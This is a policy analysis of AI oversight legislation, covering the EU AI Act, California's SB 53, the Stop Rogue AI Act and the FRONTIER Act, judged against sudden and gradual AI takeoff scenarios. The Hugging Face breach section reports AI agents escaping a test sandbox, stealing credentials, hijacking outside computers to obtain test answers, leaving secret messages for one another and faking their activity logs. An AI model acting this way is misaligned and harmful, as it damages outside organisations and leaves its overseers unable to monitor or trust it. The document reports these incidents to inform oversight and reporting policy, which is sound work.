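That reading still leaves a gap for internal use. The Act's preamble exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on its next model fits this description. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but a court might not apply them to a model that never leaves the company.

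A European restriction has the same limit as a British shutdown order, because an American developer could keep using its model at home. Losing European customers for six months might not deter it, but the threat is much stronger in a ten-year takeoff, when developers need European revenue to help pay for chips. Officials are at least monitoring the automation of AI research, which could start a sudden takeoff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office included it in a review of technological developments given to the Act's advisory forum in November.

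### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would start with standards and leave out most of the EU AI Act's other mechanisms. Axios first reported the bill in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance, a year to develop standards for organisations that use AI agents.

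Under the bill described in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026), NIST would explain how to keep an inventory of every agent on a network, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents in real time, and revoke an agent's access at any moment. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The standards would serve as guidance for other organisations.

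The bill mainly covers the networks where agents operate, so it would do little about a takeoff inside a developer's own research department. But a contractor that had installed the means to cut off an agent could use them within minutes, without waiting for an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security. Putting those means in place would take longer. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the standards would be due in mid-2028, and agencies would then have to start buying systems that met them.

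Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, which sells services based on the internet's domain name system, praises the bill for promoting standards built on that system.

### Do standards freeze current practice?

A common objection is that standards lock in today's methods. Once a company has paid to comply and gained a presumption of conformity, it has little reason to switch to a better method that regulators may not recognise. This is a bigger worry for AI than for lifts or toys, because the methods for testing AI are so new. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists AI's random behaviour and dependence on data among the reasons it is hard to standardise.

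Standard-setters can answer that a standard doesn't have to prescribe a particular technique. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. A company can keep that system while changing its tests. The draft cybersecurity standard gives criteria for judging whether a solution meets a security goal, so a company could adopt a better solution without waiting for a new standard. CEN and CENELEC also review their standards at least every five years.

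That answer is fairly convincing for a ten-year takeoff, which leaves time for two reviews. A six-month takeoff would probably leave time for none.

Writing standards faster would reduce the problem but could make the standards worse. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The Code of Practice suggests a way to get some of the benefits of both speed and consensus. A small group of experts could write a provisional code within a year, and the committee could later turn the parts that worked into a standard.

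## Incident reporting: California's SB 53 and the AI agent breaches of 2026

Officials can improve standards and licence conditions only if they know what goes wrong with AI systems. In 2025 California passed the first American incident reporting law for frontier AI, a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill. Several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the law's first year.

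### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

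Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the public could get a false sense of security. He did not mention the shutdown requirement or the penalties. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

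Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that approach. The law firm Fisher Phillips' guide, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, describes it as favouring evidence and standardised disclosure over prescriptive controls. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

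SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It left out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits, the state board and the attorney general's power to hold developers liable for harm.

Newsom's veto message doesn't explain these changes well, because SB 53 also selects models by size. Most of its duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. If size thresholds had been his decisive objection, he would likely have vetoed SB 53 too.

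Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", as quoted in Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener told legislators that the last amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's authority to issue regulations. He said they also let companies send risk assessments of internally used models to the state in confidence, whereas an earlier version would have made the assessments public.

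In a press release published by the California Senate, Wiener's office presented the result more favourably, saying that SB 53 turns companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law so that every company competes on the same terms. A company finds it harder to call a duty unworkable after promising to perform it. OpenAI nevertheless opposed SB 53 too, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

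The cost to developers probably explains most of the difference, since publishing a plan is cheap and a shutdown duty combined with liability could be very expensive. For advocates, the compromise at least came quickly. SB 53 took effect just under two years after SB 1047 was introduced, about half the four years that the timing test assumed for Congress.

### What developers must report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

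- Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

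Only the last kind can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

The developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to Cal OES.

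SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the AI Kill Switch Act does. None of the four definitions requires a developer to have released the model, and a report must say whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

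The law gives Cal OES no power to stop a model. The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, but from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly summary that leaves out companies' names.

A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day. Developers below the threshold must also report, but the fine does not apply to them. A new company with a very powerful model and few sales would therefore have little reason to fear the consequences of not reporting.

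*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough".

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Code of Practice has its own reporting commitments.

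| Rule | Legal force | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law since 1 January 2026 | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Framework similar to California's |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitments | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

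The European scale is useful because it makes reporting a cyberattack urgent even if nobody has died. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Congress could override the state laws with a federal one, although SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

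The breach began in an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The California Assembly background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' usual safety restrictions for the test. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that connected their isolated environment to the internet and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, so they stole login credentials and took over outside computers to reach its servers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

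Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, named none, but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The state knew about the incidents only because the companies chose to publish them.

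A developer may have filed a report since then, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders may have no way to find out before the first yearly summary.

Snow's reading is easy to defend for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is less clear. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026, Mission Local) reports that outside investigators found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception to subvert monitoring, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. But a prosecutor would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is difficult when the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

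The investigators published these findings about two weeks after Snow spoke. Cal OES did not publicly change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Bauer-Kahan also objected at the hearing that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025), however, cites outside analysts who estimated that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had already exceeded the computing threshold. Kyla Guru, a cyber policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that a non-frontier model had been involved in the company's own incidents and asked whether the threshold should be lower. Her example supports Newsom's 2024 objection to size limits, though he later signed a law that relies on them.

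### Would SB 1047 have helped?

Wiener believes that SB 1047, which set a 72-hour reporting deadline, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. His view is plausible because the bill defined incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. It would have counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if that behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have argued that breaking in to obtain test answers did not increase that risk.

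The shutdown requirement would have made less difference, because OpenAI already had a way to stop its agents but had not noticed that it needed to. The company told the hearing that it stopped the tests and deactivated the unreleased model once it discovered what was happening.

Yearly audits might have revealed the weak monitoring earlier. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California begin to set up mandatory audits and require measures against loss of control. An unnamed former OpenAI employee estimated the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who opposed the bill in 2024, said they had no regrets. Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI, through a new safety institute.

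OpenAI wants California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its August request for compulsory monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description, which does not require deaths or a billion dollars of damage. However, the quoted request is for monitoring, so legislators would still have to add such conduct to the list of incidents that developers must report.

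### How long the incidents took to come out

The Hugging Face breach became public quickly compared with other incidents from the same months.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 9 July | OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | 12 days |
| AI access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Notice to the government, 10 September | 84 days |
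| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Tests dating back to April | Anthropic's public statement, 30 July | 91 to 120 days, if the first breach was in April |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Reuters report, 4 September | 96 to 126 days |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, 11 days after the hacking began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, so officials everywhere could have known by then. Even if the breach had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it.

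Anthropic discovered its breaches only because of OpenAI's announcement. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and Claude, which had been told it had no internet access, got into the systems of real companies with names similar to those in the exercise. Since the review started after 21 July, Anthropic published within nine days of finding the first case.

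In both cases, a shorter legal deadline would have changed little. Once OpenAI had identified its agents, it took less time than New York's 72-hour deadline would have allowed. Most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened, and a reporting deadline doesn't start until then. The Medicare and German intervals don't show how much of each delay was due to slow detection and how much to slow disclosure.

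The date of discovery can also be disputed. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Its July statement came between 51 and 81 days after that. Calvin says it is an open question what the company knew and when. The outside investigators could not settle it because OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A law could avoid some of this dispute by starting the clock when a developer first has reason to suspect an incident, with a short preliminary notice that the developer can correct later.

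### What the delays would mean in a sudden takeoff

If an AI agent breaks out of a test one month into a six-month takeoff, about 150 days remain. If the developer takes 11 days to notice, as OpenAI did, and the report, order and shutdown take another 20 days, as in the earlier AI Kill Switch Act example, 119 days are left when the system stops. If the developer takes 90 days to notice, only 40 are left.

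Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to one would save 14 days, while noticing a breach after 11 days instead of 90 would save 79. Advocates who expect a sudden takeoff should therefore care more about monitoring than about the reporting deadline. They would also want developers to check old logs regularly, since Anthropic might have found its breaches months earlier if it had done so.

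Like the AI Kill Switch Act, SB 53 would miss an obedient system that accelerated its developer's research. The quarterly summaries of internal risk might mention the acceleration, but only if the developer had assessed that risk, and a summary could arrive three months after the acceleration began. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. The report on research speed-ups suggested earlier for Anthropic's framework would cover this case better than an incident report.

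An employee might give a faster warning. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing such risks. A research engineer who noticed that the models had started doing most of her team's work might not qualify, although general California law protects employees who report suspected violations. Extending SB 53's protection to all technical staff would need only a short amendment.

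Cal OES would also need to be ready. The law had been in force for seven months when Snow testified, and his office was still writing its procedures for responding to a serious AI report. After the summer's incidents, it briefed developers on their reporting duties. If a sudden takeoff had started in January 2026, it might have ended before those procedures were finished.

### Could a report trigger emergency powers?

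A report could start an emergency process only if the reporting law and the emergency law covered the same events, and at present they would not. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model causes a covered incident if it hides an action from monitoring. SB 53 covers such deception only if it also shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore decide that it did not have to report an event to California even though the event would justify a federal shutdown order.

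The report must also reach somebody who can act on it. Cal OES may forward a report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and the law requires it to strongly consider trade secrets and security first. Requiring it to forward any report of deception or loss of control within 24 hours would remove one possible delay.

Making the shutdown automatic would be a mistake. If every report could lead to the shutdown of a company's main product, its lawyers would look for reasons not to call an event an incident. Its engineers might also prefer not to investigate, since a developer can already avoid a reporting duty by failing to discover anything. False alarms would be expensive too.

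A report could instead give officials immediate access to the developer's logs and staff and let them decide on a shutdown. The law would require developers to report, within 24 hours, a few types of event that they can recognise without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, such as an agent entering an outside organisation's systems without permission, copying its own weights or altering its activity logs. A fuller explanation could follow within 15 days. Officials would receive more reports about minor events, the burden Cal OES wants to avoid, but only a few companies would send them.

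Independent checks would take longer than the first notice. The outside investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, or about a fifth of a six-month takeoff. Officials could issue a temporary order based on the developer's own evidence and let investigators confirm or reject it within a few weeks, rather than wait for the independent finding that the Cato Institute recommends.

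### What reporting adds in a gradual takeoff

Anthropic's log review shows how incident reports can help over several years. Another company's disclosure led Anthropic to find the same kind of failure and change its tests. SB 53 could weaken this effect, because a confidential report to Cal OES would not have warned Anthropic, and a yearly summary could have reached it many months later. Cal OES could promptly send developers a technical warning that leaves out the reporting company's name.

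Over ten years, a good record of incidents could also help standards committees, courts and insurers, but the law won't produce one if its definitions exclude nearly all incidents. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

Relying on voluntary disclosure is risky because companies differ and can change their minds. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' practices in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI described plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, but the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Reuters, not OpenAI, made the German incident public.

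Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but this requirement covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Legislators would therefore have to take up any change to the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the Hugging Face breach out of the reporting system, without waiting for the department.

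## One bill with both kinds of measure: the FRONTIER Act

California's emergency office can receive reports about AI incidents but cannot stop a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan US House bill, would give the federal Commerce Department both powers and add a system of outside audits. In exchange, the bill as introduced would bar states from making most of their own rules on the same subjects.

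Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's record of House actions, *US HB9925* (2026), gives that date, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced the bill that day. In June the two had released only a discussion draft of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, though Crowell & Moring dates the FRONTIER Act to that month.

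### What developers would have to do

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places companies in three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. It must report serious incidents and publish an account of each new model, including any risk assessments, by the time it deploys the model.
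- A *large frontier developer* has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and normally send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months.
- A *very large frontier developer* has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor that the government has licensed.

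The auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan, so a weak plan could pass. The verifier has to judge whether the plan is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a company that expected $2 trillion of benefits from a model could, on a simple calculation, accept a 10% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems would do this calculation themselves.

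The bill's incident reporting rules would be stricter than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. The bill's exception for tests applies only to incidents of deception.

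The computing threshold would become less effective as algorithms improved, because a developer could match today's covered models with too little computing power to have any obligations under the bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

### From a report to an emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". As in SB 53, the risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. "Imminent" means that the risk is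 present or impending.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. That order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with supporting facts. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

The reports and audits could supply those facts. Verifiers would have access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, including records about internal use. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time. An incident report might therefore prompt an assessment, which might justify a provisional order. Investigators could then use the next few weeks to find out whether a final order was necessary.

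Suppose a verifier decides on day 30 of a six-month takeoff that an internal model is about to escape its developer's control. The verifier informs the Secretary on day 33, and the developer receives a provisional order, effective immediately, on day 35. The developer requests a hearing on the last permitted day, day 45, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule on it. That leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 80. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so if the agency missed that date, it would have to allow the model to be restarted. A final order issued on time would last until at least day 165.

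A lawsuit would be unlikely to interrupt the first stage, because courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the Secretary issued a final order. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. These limits address some of the Cato Institute's worries about open-ended emergencies. An order would not lapse just because Congress failed to vote. The fine for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in the Kill Switch Act, but anyone who wilfully violated an order could also face up to ten years in prison.

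### A power over unreleased models

The order would cover more of a developer's internal activity than a shutdown power limited to released systems. It has no customer or revenue test, so it would apply even to a company that sold nothing. It could stop training as well as use. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on the model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by switching to such a successor.

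The FRONTIER Act also differs from the AI Kill Switch Act in that the Secretary could act on a forecast, rather than only after an incident has happened. That is an advantage when one incident could be catastrophic, but forecasts are easier to dispute, and a judge could set aside a final order as arbitrary.

An obedient model that greatly sped up its developer's research would still be a difficult case. The Secretary could argue that the research was about to produce a successor that would evade control, an argument that neither the Kill Switch Act nor California's SB 53 allows. But the Secretary would have to show that the danger was impending, using evidence about a model that did not exist yet.

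The emergency section would also be the only basis on which federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the section. This would discourage presidents from stretching other laws. Advocates who want both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act should ask for a cross-reference. Without one, a developer could use the FRONTIER Act to challenge orders under the Kill Switch Act.

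### The order would arrive before the evidence

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, its parts would start at different times.

| Part | Delay in the bill | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | None | 1 July 2027 |
| Bar on state rules | None | 1 July 2027 |
| Channel for incident reports | Up to 180 days | By 28 December 2027 |
| Safety plans and yearly audits | One year | 1 July 2028 |
| Independent verification | One year after the first licensed verifier is available | 1 July 2029, if that takes a year |

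In a takeoff that began in July 2027, the Secretary would have the power to stop a model but might have to rely on information its developer volunteered. The audits would be much more useful in a takeoff that began in 2030 or lasted ten years.

The second row is a bigger problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that state safeguards would end immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which generally praised the bill, also wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Without that change, a six-month takeoff could begin and end after California's reporting law is displaced but before the federal reporting channel opens.

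### The price in state law

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules about how people use AI, and protections for children.

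The bar on state laws would apply to all AI developers, but the federal duties would apply only above 10²⁶ operations. If a small company built a dangerous model with less computing power, the bill would not require it to report an incident, and states could not require it to either.

If states lost the power to pass new laws, it would matter little in a sudden takeoff once the federal system was working, because they would have little time to use that power anyway. The loss could matter a great deal in a gradual takeoff. California went from SB 1047 to a working law in under two years, and other states could learn from its mistakes over the next eight. The emergency order that advocates would get in exchange is most valuable in a sudden takeoff, so someone confident that takeoff will be sudden should find the trade attractive, as long as the gap at the start is closed.

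Trahan's outline of 19 November would change the terms by keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one and overriding weaker ones, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". According to a Politico story relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Those duties would cover the obedient model that speeds up research, since auditors could examine the acceleration itself. Much would depend on details that Trahan had not published by the end of November.

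A floor also creates disputes over which law is more protective. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone, which is stricter than the federal bill on timing but weaker on coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. If a federal court decides, companies could spend years in litigation before they know which rule to follow.

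### Who supported each version

The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan finally agreed to join him as a sponsor, and wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

Their June draft would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Two technology trade groups backed it, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those that objected to the preemption (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson complained that it turned the existing floor of state legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan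 AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year suspension.

The July bill narrowed preemption to the three areas but dropped the three-year limit, so it would block fewer state laws than the draft but block them indefinitely. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. Carson's group welcomed some of the changes but still opposed the preemption clause. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Several other supporters quoted there say it still needs work. By mid-November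 the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

The November version should appeal to Democrats who want a floor. Lieu had already said that he would reject a ceiling, although Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a testing and audit bill of his own. The November version may lose Obernolte's support, since he had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported them. It also gives the technology industry less reason to help, because a floor would leave companies following different rules in different states. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said at a December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

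### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, so from January they can pass a bill in the House without Obernolte or any other Republican. In the Senate, they will have 56 seats, four short of the votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every Democrat voted to override him, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Dropping Obernolte could therefore make it harder to win the Republican votes needed to pass the bill in the Senate or override a veto.

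Trump has reasons to object. His administration's March framework opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and asked Congress to override burdensome state laws (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). The November version would add a regulator within the Commerce Department and preserve the strictest state laws. The White House also helped stop a Republican's bill in Utah that had the same computing threshold and similar reporting duties, calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

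In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, before the current Congress ends. With the bill still being rewritten at the end of November, that schedule looks unrealistic. The year-end defence bill is the most likely way for any AI measure to pass in time, but lawmakers are mainly trying to add chip export limits to it, which House leaders of both parties support.

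In January the FRONTIER Act will face more competition. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led testing process. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will enter the House with an agenda that includes independently verified safety standards. A narrower proposal from Representative Whitesides's office would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track AI self-improvement and let federal evaluators request developers' internal measurements of it. This could provide the missing evidence of acceleration without a fight over preemption.

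### Does bundling help?

One large bill saves advocates some work. They can explain reporting, audits and emergency powers in the same meeting, and a legislator who cares about only one of them may vote for all three. But a large bill can also get stuck in more committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the 269-page June package would have gone to as many as eight. The package was split up, and 11 pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July. Splitting it had helped with that first step, but by mid-September none of the pieces had reached the House floor.

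The choice also depends on how useful each part is without the other. Suppose a reporting bill and an emergency-order bill each have a 30% chance of passing, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 51%, but the chance that both pass is only 9%. A combined bill with a 30% chance of passing would raise the chance of getting both measures from 9% to 30%, but it would also raise the chance of getting neither from 49% to 70%. In a gradual takeoff, reporting is useful even without an emergency power. In a sudden takeoff, the government may issue an order too late if it has no reports, and reports may change nothing if it can't issue an order. The case for bundling is therefore stronger for advocates who expect a sudden takeoff.

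Congress can sometimes pass a bill by removing its contested part. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which then became law. The budget bill didn't need the moratorium to attract votes, but the FRONTIER Act may need its preemption clause for that purpose. Removing the clause could therefore lose more Republican votes than it gains Democratic ones.

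Advocates can still press for smaller changes without settling that argument. Congress could delay preemption until each federal duty takes effect, and let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it. Both changes would take only a few lines, and companies would still get the single national standard they want once the federal system is running.

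## Emergency laws drafted before the crisis: the 2008 bank rescue

Some measures cannot pass until something goes badly wrong. Advocates can draft them in advance and wait for a crisis to change legislators' minds, which costs much less than running a full campaign. US Treasury officials did something similar in 2008, when they sketched a bank rescue five months before asking Congress for one.

### The "Break the Glass" memo

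The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over the weekend of 14 March 2008, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent J.P. Morgan the money to buy it. Treasury officials then began planning for a worse crisis. Two of them, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a ten-page memo called the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan. On 15 April, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke.

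The officials had in mind a fund of $500 billion. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, lists the four options they considered:

- Buy the banks' bad mortgage-related assets.
- Insure those assets against losses.
- Buy stakes in the banks, which would give them more capital to absorb losses.
- Refinance risky mortgages into loans that the government guaranteed.

The memo went through more than a dozen versions but never became a bill. *Break the Glass* (McCormick, 2023) quotes Kashkari as later saying it had "No details, just concepts". Andrew Ross Sorkin, a journalist who obtained the memo, quotes two of its objections to buying bad assets in a note reposted in *CNBC: Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013): banks might not start lending again, and the purchases alone would do nothing for homeowners. Both became common complaints about the rescue.

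Officials didn't ask Congress for the money that spring. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would agree. Three of his former colleagues add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018) that a failed request might have set off the collapse officials wanted to prevent. A request for emergency AI powers could backfire in a different way, if developers hurried to finish their riskiest work before the law passed.

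### From three pages to a law

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders three days later, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy mortgage-related assets. One section would have barred every court from reviewing the secretary's decisions.

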